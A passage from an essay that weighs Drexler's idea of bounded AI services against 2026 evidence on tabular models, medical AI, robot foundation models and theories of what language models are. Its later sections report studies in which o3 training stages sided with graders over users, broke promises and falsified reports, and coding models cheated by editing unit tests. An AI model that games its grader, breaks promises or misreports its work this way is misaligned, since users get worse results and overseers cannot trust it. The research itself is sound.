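Here α<sub>k</sub> is how common task *k* is and L<sub>k</sub> is the loss on it. The first sum is the loss of a set of perfect specialists. The second sum is the "Generalist's Penalty", which grows as the shared weights move away from the best weights for each task. The subscript H<sub>k</sub> means that the distance counts more when small changes to the weights do more harm to that task.

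Suppose a model has a single weight and two equally common tasks, one it does best when the weight is 0 and the other when it is 2. If both tasks are equally sensitive (H = 1), the best compromise is a weight of 1, and the penalty is ½. Adding a third task that needs a weight of 10 would move the compromise away from the first two and make the model worse at both.

The argument assumes that each task has one best setting of the weights nearby and that errors rise in every direction away from it. A network with billions of weights usually has many settings that do a task about equally well. If one of these is also among the best for every other task, the penalty is zero. That would explain why medical pretraining helped small models much more clearly than it has helped large ones.

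The formula also compares the general model with specialists that are already at their best settings. A specialist trained on only a few hundred examples may never get close to those settings, while a general model can draw on what it learned from other tasks. Liao and colleagues also claim that specialists with a good router can learn exponentially more efficiently than a single learner. But the single learner in that comparison makes no use of the structure in its data, which is a poor description of a language model.

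Training one network on many tasks hurts performance when the tasks conflict and improves it when learning one helps with another. For text, the gains have mostly been larger than the losses, contrary to what Drexler expected. It is still unclear whether the same is true of information that people don't usually write down in sentences.

### Tables of data

A bank that wants to catch card fraud has a table with a row for each payment and columns that might include the amount, the country, the time of day, the type of shop and whether the payment turned out to be fraudulent. For years, the standard tool for such tables has been an ensemble of decision trees.

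A decision tree asks a series of simple questions, such as whether the amount is over 500 and whether the card is abroad, and ends with a score. One small tree is a poor detector. In gradient boosting, the bank trains a second tree to correct the errors of the first, a third to correct what remains, and so on:

$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \eta\, h_m(x).$$

F<sub>m</sub>(x) is the score for payment *x* after *m* trees, h<sub>m</sub> is the newest tree, and η is a small number that limits how much each tree contributes. The finished model can only predict one column of one table.

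Boosted trees outperformed neural networks on tabular data for a long time. Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026), in *TabFM*, attribute this to how trees handle missing entries, columns that mix numbers and categories, and numbers on very different scales. In earlier benchmarks, trees consistently beat networks trained separately on each table. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) uses CatBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, as a baseline because it performs very well without tuning.

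TabFM, from Google Research, replaces the separate training with a pretrained model. The user gives it a table in which some rows have answers and others don't, and it fills in the missing answers in one pass, with no change to its weights. In symbols, it estimates

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}),$$

the probability of each answer *y* for a new row *x*, given the completed rows 𝒟. A language model does something similar when it picks up a sorting task from a few examples in its prompt.

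TabFM was trained only on artificial tables. Google's researchers generated them by drawing random networks of cause and effect, connecting the columns with randomly chosen formulas, and then adding noise and missing values. The model received some complete rows from each table and had to predict the answers for the rest. Because every table followed different rules, the model had to learn to work out a table's rules from examples.

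Google tested TabFM on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, against 67 configurations of other methods (including tuned tree ensembles). TabArena gives each method an Elo rating, as in chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1,000. On category-prediction tasks, TabFM scored 1,769 without tuning. The best version of AutoGluon, a program that trains many kinds of model on a table and combines them, scored 1,670. On number-prediction tasks, TabFM led by 2,055 to 1,851. No boosted-tree model ranks in the top twelve on its own for either type of task, although AutoGluon can include such trees in its combinations.

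These ratings measure how often a method wins, not how much better it is. On the usual Elo scale, TabFM's lead over AutoGluon means it would win about 64% of comparisons when predicting categories and 76% when predicting numbers. But its typical error was only about 5% lower for categories and 2% lower for numbers. A bank might pay for 5% fewer mistakes, or it might decide the improvement didn't justify replacing a system its staff understood.

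The benchmark also leaves out some of what makes fraud difficult. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on a rival pretrained model, notes that TabArena's maintainers chose its datasets from 1,053 candidates to represent real tables, with up to 100,000 rows. A large bank handles far more payments than that. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) adds that TabArena's tasks are independent and identically distributed, so the test rows follow the same patterns as the training rows. Fraudsters change their methods when the old ones stop working, so next month's fraud may look different. This is a problem for trees too, and a pretrained model might handle it better, since the bank could give it last week's payments as input without retraining it. TabArena doesn't measure which kind of model copes better with such changes.

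Speed and cost also favour trees. Once a bank has trained them, they score a payment mostly by comparing numbers with thresholds, which an ordinary processor can do almost instantly. TabFM has about 409 million parameters and must also process the example rows. Google trained it with at most 16,384 rows at a time. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) describes a compromise in which a company distills a pretrained table model into boosted trees. The company still runs a small, narrow model, but trains it on the larger model's predictions.

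### Models for a whole type of data

TabFM, a single pretrained model, can now replace thousands of small models that companies used to train separately. Drexler's critics expected this kind of consolidation. But TabFM is not a language model, and it can't hold a conversation or translate a letter. In Drexler's picture of task space, it is one fairly large tile that covers predictions from tables, and it has its own network design. So far, the evidence from tables supports his view that it would be surprising if one design were best for everything.

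The best results on TabArena came from combining the two kinds of model. In a version called TabFM-Auto, Google's general model Gemini 3.8 Flash writes programs that clean up each table and create useful new columns, and TabFM makes the predictions. Gemini then revises its programs based on how accurate the predictions were. This raised the rating from 1,769 to 1,941 for predicting categories and from 2,055 to 2,392 for predicting numbers, and TabFM-Auto came first in nearly three quarters of the trials on numbers. TabFM-Auto is a good example of what Drexler described in a section of his 2019 report titled "Broadly-capable systems coordinate narrower systems", although Gemini is far broader than any single system he had in mind.

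*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) recommends the same arrangement for medicine, with a general language model doing the reasoning and calling on specialist models to read scans and signals from the body. The wound photographs are a reason for caution, because general chatbots read them better than the specialist models did. Whether the arrangement is worth using depends on how much better the specialist is at its part of the work, which Google could measure for tables.

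The type of data probably explains much of why models in other fields remain specialized. A weather model learns from past measurements of the atmosphere, and AlphaFold learned from known protein structures. Text about the weather would be a poor substitute for those measurements. An online shop's recommendations depend on its customers' clicks, a private record that means nothing outside the shop, and the shop has to choose among its products before the page loads. A language model could still help in all of these fields by reading reviews or writing code, without replacing the model that makes the prediction.

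In medicine, regulation also gives narrow systems an advantage, even if a general one is equally accurate. Regulators normally approve a device for a stated purpose, and a program that looks for one disease in one type of scan is much easier to test than one that will answer any question.

### Counting users and counting models

Spichak reports that OpenEvidence estimates 40% of physicians use its service, and Feng and colleagues put its traffic at more than a million questions a day. These figures show that a specialized product can survive alongside strong general models, but not that it gives better answers, because doctors may choose it for its layout and references. One paediatrician told Spichak that this was part of his reason for using it. Many doctors, including Rodman, also use both kinds of tool and would count as users of each.

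Adoption and test scores are weak evidence of whether patients do better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the first of the two OpenEvidence studies, told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Rodman thought this standard was too high for a reference work, which nobody expects to measurably affect patients' health.

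Counting models instead of users makes narrow AI look more dominant than it is. A bank with 200 tables may have 200 tree models and one language model, yet the language model may do more of the bank's work. If the bank replaced all 200 tree models with TabFM, the number of narrow models would fall sharply, but the bank would have automated the same work. A count of approved medical devices has the same bias, since a hospital needs many single-purpose programs to cover what one broader program could do.

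## Generalist robot and game-playing models

Controlling robots is a harder test for a general model than working with text. Two robot arms may have different joints, cameras and grippers, so the same command can move them differently, and an arm may need fifty commands a second. Training data is also scarce. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) cites the roboticist Ken Goldberg's point that language and vision models could learn from the internet, but no dataset of that scale pairs observations with a robot's commands.

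### One network for words, buttons and joints

DeepMind's Gato was an early attempt to use one network for many kinds of tasks. The same weights could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) describes its training on 604 tasks. Gato had about 1.2 billion weights, few enough to control a robot in real time.

Gato can cover such different tasks because it treats all of them as sequences of tokens.

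| Kind of data | How Gato represents it |
|---|---|
| Text | Pieces of words, numbered 0 to 31,999 |
| Button presses | Whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint positions and forces | A scale from −1 to 1 with 1,024 steps, numbered 32,000 to 33,023 |
| Images | Squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which a small network turns into vectors |

A joint reading of 0.5, for example, is three-quarters of the way up the scale, so it becomes token 32,768. Training then works much as it does for a language model. Gato lowers the average of

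$$-\sum_l m_l \log p(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1}),$$

where s<sub>l</sub> is the token at position *l*. The number m<sub>l</sub> is 1 for text and actions and 0 for images and sensor readings, so Gato learns what to write and do without having to predict what it will see.

To play a game, Gato receives part of a recorded demonstration as a prompt, followed by the current screen. It generates tokens, which the software turns into button presses. The software then adds the next screen to the sequence, and the cycle repeats.

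Most of Gato's training data for simulated control tasks came from reinforcement-learning agents that had each trained on particular environments. Reed and colleagues recorded these experts and found it best to keep only episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's score. Gato scored more than half as well as the expert on over 450 of the 604 tasks. That breadth is remarkable, but a system that does half as well as an expert is not good enough to replace it.

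Atari provides the fairest test of whether breadth reduces performance. Reed and colleagues trained a second model, with the same design and size as Gato, only on 51 Atari games. It beat the average human at 44 of them, while Gato matched or beat the average human at 23. In the seven games where the Atari-only model did not beat the average human, the experts whose recorded play it learned from were also below the human average, so it did as well as its data allowed.

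This result supports Drexler's claim about diminishing returns better than most of the comparisons in finance and medicine do, because the two models were the same size. The winner was also moderately broad, as Drexler expected services to be. However, less than a tenth of Gato's training sequences came from those 51 games, so it may have lost partly because it had too little training on them. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato might do better.

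### Whether Gato's tasks helped one another

Reed and colleagues also tested whether learning some tasks made others easier to learn. They held back four tasks, pretrained smaller versions of Gato on different mixtures of data, and fine-tuned each version on a few demonstrations of a held-back task.

The results varied by task. Pretraining on all the data worked best for swinging up a pole on a cart and for a simulated assembly task, and pretraining on data from the same family of tasks came second. Pretraining on text and images alone didn't help with the pole and made assembly worse. It helped with collecting apples in a 3D world, but data from that same world was enough to get close to the maximum score. The version with no pretraining seemed to do best at the Atari game Boxing.

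Gato did better with real blocks. Its training data included the robot arm stacking red blocks on blue ones. Reed and colleagues collected 500 demonstrations of stacking blue blocks on green ones in under three hours. After fine-tuning on them, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a model trained from scratch on the new task. This is strong evidence that training on one kind of stacking helps with another, but it doesn't show that training on captions or Atari games helps with stacking.

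Later game-playing generalists start from a model already trained on images and language. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one that plays video games, operates software through its screen, navigates, and controls simulated robots. The paper reports that it matches or beats specialist systems on many benchmarks. When a simulated robot had to pick up objects in unfamiliar surroundings, the generalist succeeded 83% of the time. It beat a specialist trained by reinforcement learning, although only the specialist had access to the simulator's exact state. The two learned from different data, though, so the comparison is better evidence about their overall design and training than about the effect of training on many kinds of tasks.

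Some investors are betting that skills learned from games will transfer to physical robots. General Intuition, a New York company that trains robot models on recordings of video games, was valued at $2.3 billion in July 2026, according to 新浪网's *物理AI底座战争* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model turns images and an instruction into robot movements. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *RT-2* and built one such model at Google DeepMind.

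1. They started with a pretrained vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and writes an answer. The largest one they used had 55 billion weights.
2. They took recordings of robots at work. Thirteen robots had produced these over 17 months in an office kitchen, and each recording came with a short description of the task, such as picking up a can.
3. They wrote each movement as eight whole numbers. Three give the change in the hand's position, three its rotation and one the opening of the gripper, and the last marks the end of the task. Apart from this end marker, each number picks one of 256 steps. If the hand could move five centimetres either way, each step would be about 0.4 millimetres.
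4. They fine-tuned the model to answer the question of what the robot should do next with these numbers. They kept some of the original web data in the mixture, which made the model better at handling new situations.

The software runs the robot by sending the model a camera image and the instruction, converting the model's answer into a movement, and repeating with a new image. During this loop, the software restricts the model to movement tokens. In the terms used for Drexler's services, the model is then bounded in output but not in competence, because the same weights can still answer ordinary questions about a picture.

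Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials and gave the comparison models the same robot data as RT-2. RT-2 handled unfamiliar objects much better and could follow instructions that its robot data had never included. When asked for an improvised hammer, for example, it could choose a rock. One of the comparison models had only 35 million weights, so RT-2's size may explain part of its advantage, along with its web data. Knowledge from the web helped RT-2 decide which object to pick up, but its physical skills remained limited to those in the robot recordings.

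### Learning from other people's robots

A single laboratory's recordings cover only a few tasks on one or two robots. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot. It roughly converted the actions to a common format of seven numbers, but the same number could stand for a position on one robot and a speed on another, so the model had to learn the difference.

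O'Neill and colleagues then retrained RT-2 and its predecessor RT-1 on data from nine robot arms. The new models could outperform models trained only on data from the robot and setting used in the test. Those models had less data by design, since the experiment was meant to find out whether recordings of other people's robots were useful. A laboratory with a million recordings of its own robot might have gained much less from the others' data.

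### Matching the specialists in 2026

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a general robot model from Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion weights. Without fine-tuning for any single task, the model did the difficult jobs of making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes about as reliably as earlier models that the company had trained separately for each job by reinforcement learning. It also folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour than those specialists.

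But π0.7 had learned partly from recordings of the specialists at work. When Ai and colleagues left out recordings of earlier models made during evaluations, the new model did significantly worse on all these tasks. The comparison was also unequal because the specialists had not received the general model's data. As with Gato, developers first had to train specialists for the generalist to learn from, but unlike Gato, π0.7 kept up with them.

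π0.7 provides better evidence than Gato that training on some tasks improves performance on others. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of their robot data and another without a random fifth, so both had the same amount of data. The version without the most varied data did much worse on short tasks it had not been trained on.

They also tested whether the model could transfer a skill to another robot. Most of its recordings of laundry folding came from a light two-armed robot, and none came from a pair of larger, heavier industrial arms called UR5e. The model folded shirts successfully with the UR5e arms 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control and completed slightly more of the task on average (90.9% against 85.6%). The model often gripped the cloth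 from directly above, which suited the larger arms better than the tilted grip in its recordings, so it was doing more than copying movements.

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, but only 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. It can't yet cook a sweet potato in an air fryer just because someone asks. A person has to talk it through the steps, after which developers can use those instructions to train a planner that gives them automatically. Ai and colleagues also admit that with so much varied data, it is hard to be sure that a task is really new.

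Another company, Generalist, has further reduced the amount of teaching a robot needs. Its GEN-1.5 model can attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights, according to *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The demonstration works like a prompt. It is too short to teach a robot how to grasp, so it mostly indicates which of its existing skills to use. The company's previous model was trained on more than 500,000 hours of physical data and raised average success on several simple tasks from 64% to 99%.

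*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) describes models that take the point where the robot should touch an object instead of a written instruction. In unfamiliar scenes they beat π0.5, an earlier general model from Physical Intelligence. This may reflect a weakness of language as an input rather than of generality, because a sentence is a clumsy way to specify a grip. *DM0* (2026) departs from the usual training method by training a model on web data, driving logs and robot recordings together from the start. The model beat π0.5 on a benchmark that tests specialist and generalist versions separately.

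### What a new robot still needs

Companies that use these models still fine-tune them a good deal. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service through which customers upload demonstrations, fine-tune the company's latest model and run it on their own machines. They then test the robot and use its failures to decide what to record next. One customer, Almond, spent four days on this cycle before its robot could smooth the edges of small parts. Another is using a model to load trucks with an autonomous wheel loader. Each customer ends up with its own version of a shared base model.

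Google DeepMind reports that adapting to new hardware takes a similar amount of effort. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says that the smallest model in the family can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. That is very little compared with 17 months of data collection in a kitchen, although the announcement doesn't compare the result with a specialist trained on the same examples. The company has since released a successor, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as more dexterous, reliable and safe.

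Success rates leave out much of this work. A robot that folds 80% of shirts still needs a person or another system to notice and deal with the other 20%. Domae and colleagues sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by the main work that remained before a robot could use them. Usually somebody still had to match the model's output to the robot's controls, or get the robot to handle physical contact reliably. They put none of the 21 in the category for stopping safely and recovering from mistakes, because recovery was not yet a central subject of research on these models.

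### Slow planners and fast controllers

RT-2's largest version could produce only one to three commands a second, even on powerful remote computers. Developers now usually avoid this limit by dividing the work between a large, slow part and a small, fast one.

In π0.7, a vision-language model with 4 billion weights interprets the scene. A smaller network of 860 million weights, called the action expert, uses that model's internal activations to produce 50 commands at a time. This is one second of movement on a robot that takes 50 commands a second, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands before moving on to a new batch. A separate planner can supply the next step in words, such as "open the fridge door". An image model can add pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, updated at least every four seconds.

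π0.7 divides labour between slow and fast decisions, whereas Drexler expected developers to build different systems for different tasks. The same action expert folds shirts and makes espresso, so π0.7 is evidence that one system can cover a wide range of tasks.

π0.7 is weaker evidence for Shah's view that a single integrated network, trained end to end, will win. RT-2 came close to that ideal by using the same weights for language and movement. In π0.7, training on errors in the action expert's movements adjusts only the action expert. The vision-language model learns about movement separately, by predicting movement tokens much as RT-2 did. *DM0* describes a similar separation, meant to preserve what the larger model knows about language and images.

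Google DeepMind's design is closer to Drexler's picture. Its planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks to people, breaks a job into steps, calls a vision-language-action model to carry them out, and checks progress. It can also coordinate several different robots. The planner can call other developers' functions too, as Byrne and Xia (2025) explained of an earlier version in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*. A factory could therefore keep the planner and give it a specialist welding program. *RoboColosseum* (2026) describes SayCan, a 2022 forerunner that chose among a robot's learned skills by combining a language model's suggestions with estimates of whether each skill would work.

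These designs also differ in how easily people can inspect them. An engineer can read the instructions that pass from a planner to a controller, test either part alone, and block a dangerous call before the robot moves. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can itself stop the robot when someone comes too close. The activations that pass between π0.7's vision-language model and its action expert are much harder to interpret, and the action expert can't work without them. Drexler's safety argument relied on parts that people could isolate and test, so more of it applies to a planner and controller that can be called separately, even when both are general.

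## Whether a large language model is a service, a tool or an agent

The planner that directs one of Google's robots and the railway company's complaint sorter can both run on a large language model, and people disagree about whether such a model is a service, a tool or an agent. The answer affects whether a service built on one can be bounded in motive, meaning that it pursues nothing beyond its task. If language models have no motives of their own, these services are bounded in this way by default, but if training gives a model motives, every service built on the same weights may inherit them.

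### A simulator of characters

The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues that a network pretrained to predict the next word of a chess commentary, a ransom note or a nurse's diary has to model the commentator, the kidnapper or the nurse, but need not share their aims. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics and its characters to things that happen under those laws. In this account, only the characters have aims, and the same weights can produce characters with opposing aims.

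Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) made a similar argument about chatbots in *Role play with large language models*. Their best example is the game of twenty questions. A person playing fairly picks an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot can play without choosing an object, and if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. They warned that a chatbot playing a character who fears being shut down could still do as much harm, given the right tools, as something that really had that fear.

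On this reading, a model's apparent motives should change with its context. A company can give the model the role of a translator, but other text might give it a different role. The reading fits pretraining best, since later training rewards some characters over others. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* connects the two stages by treating motivations as high-level features that a model uses to simulate personas. If training reinforces those features along with the answers they lead to, it can make one character much more likely than the others.

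### A technology like print or electricity

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a language model summarizes what people have written in a similar way. Farrell et al. think it is a mistake to look for a mind in these models. They expect the important effects to be social, such as changes in who profits from knowledge and in how varied a culture remains.

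That describes the complaint sorter well, but it is less useful for predicting what a model will do when somebody gives it tools and leaves it to work for a day.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that safety is not a property of models, address control more directly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be as transformative as electricity, but over decades, because organizations have to change how they work before they benefit much. They think people can keep control by ordinary means such as monitoring, audits and limited permissions, and that this will become a growing share of human work. They also argue that a system that took its goals absurdly literally would fail at ordinary jobs long before anyone gave it much power. This argument works well for a system that misunderstands instructions, but less well for one that understands them and behaves well mainly when it expects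 somebody to check.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, considers agency dangerous and wants to build systems without it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part produces theories to explain what people have observed, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities instead of a single confident answer. The system could help with research or act as a guardrail by estimating how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

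A Scientist AI would be very close to a service in Drexler's sense, since it takes a question and returns an answer. But Drexler relied partly on limited competence, while Bengio relies on training to keep goals out of a system that may know a great deal. Bengio expects that prediction and goals can stay separate even in very capable systems, but that the usual mixture of imitating people and rewarding success will not keep them separate. Somebody could still turn a predictor with no goals into part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most likely produce a given result and carrying out the answer.

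### An agent by way of role play

Drexler's own position draws on several of these readings. In 2023 he wrote that language models show intelligence can emerge without goals, yet can readily role-play as AI systems that have goals, "and hence become" them. Depending on the prompt, those goals could be bounded or could involve world conquest. Role-playing such a system amounts to becoming one because a plan has the same effects whether or not the model carries it out in character.

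In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes goal-directed behaviour in AI as learned patterns that context activates. He grants that a system persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would tend to gather resources and protect itself. But he argues that high capability doesn't require such a goal, since developers optimize models to do tasks rather than to survive. He calls this difference "creature versus tool", but allows that some systems may be more than tools without being creatures.

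On this account, making an agent takes little more than a model, some tools and an instruction. Companies now do this routinely, so the fact that models can act does little to settle whether they are services, tools or agents. It is harder to tell whether training also gives them aims that no client has asked for.

In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suspects that the language people use for these systems is holding back alignment research. He suggests describing them by their "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions, often only in certain contexts. For example, a cleaning robot might have one that makes it grab trash whenever trash appears in the middle of its view. Patterns gain or lose influence during training, so researchers can ask which ones are strengthened without first deciding whether the whole system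 is an agent.

Drexler argued in his 2019 report that systems trained by reinforcement learning are not reward-seeking agents, because reward is a signal that adjusts the weights, not something the trained system receives. In 2023 he added that language models do not seek these adjustments or look for easier text to raise their reward. There is now some evidence against extending this claim to models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning.

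### Testing whether a model works for its grader

During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the model's code. One model might earn high scores by doing what its developers intend, and another by working out what the grader will reward. The two models act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, set in a world where the grader and some other authority want opposite things. The grader might prefer single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, a choice that makes no difference to how the program runs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on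 documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{rival wants the opposite}) - R(\text{grader wants the opposite},\ \text{rival wants } f),$$

where *R* is how often the model does *f*. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers included the rival because a model that learns only that graders like single quotation marks might infer that users like them too, and use them to please the users. They also kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model may recognize a stated preference as a test.

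They first tried the method on three models, each trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tests. They then applied it to four stages of a single reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. On average across 14 sets of coding tests, the later stages sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little across the stages.

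In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its job only by using it. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other version, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Stage of the o3 run | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
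|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. The late model had broken promises about as often before reading any of the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the job finished at all costs.

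In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues picked out, a user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the request indicate that a grader rewards even ones, and the model disregards the user. This is a problem for a service that is supposed to have no aim beyond the client's task, because the client gets a worse result when the model tries to satisfy the grader instead.

### How far the result goes

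These were stages of a run meant to improve capabilities, without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were short programming jobs. The rise was clear in some sets of tests, but results were mixed in others, and it was observed in one run of one model family. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

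In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developer has published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents need more work, since their own recipe took a lot of adjusting. A failed replication from a course project therefore doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a good reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

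There is other evidence that o3 is not unique. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor reading the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. This evidence is weaker, because a model can be aware of a grader without working to satisfy it.

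The method also can't show why a model seeks approval. One model might treat a good score on the current task as an end in itself, while another might pursue the score so that its developers don't interfere with a longer-term goal. Only the second resembles the agent that Drexler was arguing against, but both would side with the grader in these tests. The researchers treat reward-seeking as behavior that occurs in particular kinds of situations, which fits fairly well with Drexler's description of patterns activated by context. It also fits the simulator reading, if reinforcement learning has made the model more likely to play a character who cares about grades.

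### Variety in training

A model trained on more kinds of work may be more likely to pick up such a habit. The post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes this based on a toy mathematical model of reinforcement learning.

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they all involve insurance claims, the model has 10,000 chances to learn tricks specific to that work. If the developer spreads them over 1,000 kinds of work, each kind gets ten attempts, which is too few for the model to learn many tricks. But working out how an attempt will be graded is useful in every kind of work, so the model can still practice that habit in all 10,000.

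The toy model divides attempts into those in which the model reasons about its reward and those in which it relies on skills specific to the task. The equations resemble the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(s_R - s_L).$$

Here *p* is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, and *s<sub>R</sub>* and *s<sub>L</sub>* are the average scores with and without it. If reasoning about reward scores higher, even a very small *p* eventually grows towards 1. The toy model also assumes that both approaches improve with practice and that this improvement carries over between environments. If reasoning about reward has an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, adding environments can make it dominate even when it starts out rare.

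The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at the task itself doesn't help the reward-seeking approach at all. Relaxing that assumption would make reward-seeking more likely to win. However, one commenter pointed out that the post's model leaves out how much training each skill requires. If reasoning about reward only helps a system that already has the specific skill, improving the skill may be a better use of training. The commenter also noted that arithmetic is also useful across many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. A variety of environments favours any ability that generalizes, including most of those that developers are trying to produce.

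Still, the hypothesis would support Drexler's preference for focused training with a reason he didn't give. He expected narrow optimization to remove spare abilities. It might also reduce the advantage of habits that extend beyond the task, because a system trained on only one job can do well by learning that job. Developers of general models instead train one model on many jobs. If this produces a habit of working for the grader, the habit will be in the shared weights and therefore in every copy, as the critic in the dispute over GPT-4's copies feared.

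Narrow training does not guarantee that a model won't learn to reason about reward, though. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained only on coding tasks graded by unit tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. The toy model allows for this, because reasoning about reward can prevail in a single environment if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves quickly enough.

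The o3 results can't test the hypothesis about variety, because the later stages had more training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively. To test the effect of variety directly, researchers could train copies of one model with the same total computation, some on ten kinds of task and others on a thousand, and compare how strongly each copy sides with its grader.

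## Whether prompting or fine-tuning makes a bounded service

A company that builds a service on a general model needs to keep the model on task, and most companies do this by writing instructions, fine-tuning the model, or both. Whether the result is a bounded service depends on what "bounded" means. A service can be bounded in output (it returns only task results), in competence (it cannot do anything else, however hard someone tries to make it), or in motive (it pursues nothing beyond the task).

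Each kind of limit needs a different test. Testers can check limits on output by sending odd requests and reading the replies. Limits on competence are harder to check, because a model that declines to write a recipe looks the same as one that can't write it. Limits on motive are the hardest, because testers have to construct a situation in which the task conflicts with some other aim, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

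A limit on competence is worth the most, because it holds whatever the system's motives and whoever runs it.

### A translator built three ways

Drexler's main example of a service with broad knowledge and a bounded task was machine translation, which he described as a function that turns one string of text into another. Google had recently trained a single network on 12 language pairs. It had 278 million parameters, no more than the version for one pair, and did nearly as well as the best single-pair models. The network represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever language they came from. The training data and the scoring defined the task implicitly, so nobody had to define translation formally.

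"String to string" is a loose limit, since poems and tax returns are also strings. Google's network was limited to translation because every training example paired a sentence with its translation. Given "What is the capital of France?", such a network returns the question in French. It may have learned some association between France and Paris, but it can use that association only to translate, because training never rewarded it for answering questions.

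A company that wants a translator today can also fine-tune a general model on sentence pairs or prompt one to translate.

| | Trained only to translate | General model, fine-tuned | General model, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Almost always a translation, if sometimes a bad one | Usually a translation, less reliably for text unlike the fine-tuning data | A translation as long as the model treats the text as material and not as a request |
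| Competence | Mostly limited to translation | Broad, since the other abilities largely remain in the weights | As broad as the base model's |
| Motive | Training gave it no other aim to learn | Depends on the base model and on the fine-tuning data | Depends on the base model and its later training |

Drexler's example of translation fits the first column. He argued that task focus was a "robust and natural consequence" of training for a specific task. That is a good argument if the system has had no other training, but it doesn't apply to a model that learned to answer questions, write code and give advice before anyone asked it to translate. He also left open how many other tasks would work like translation.

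### How well instructions and fine-tuning hold

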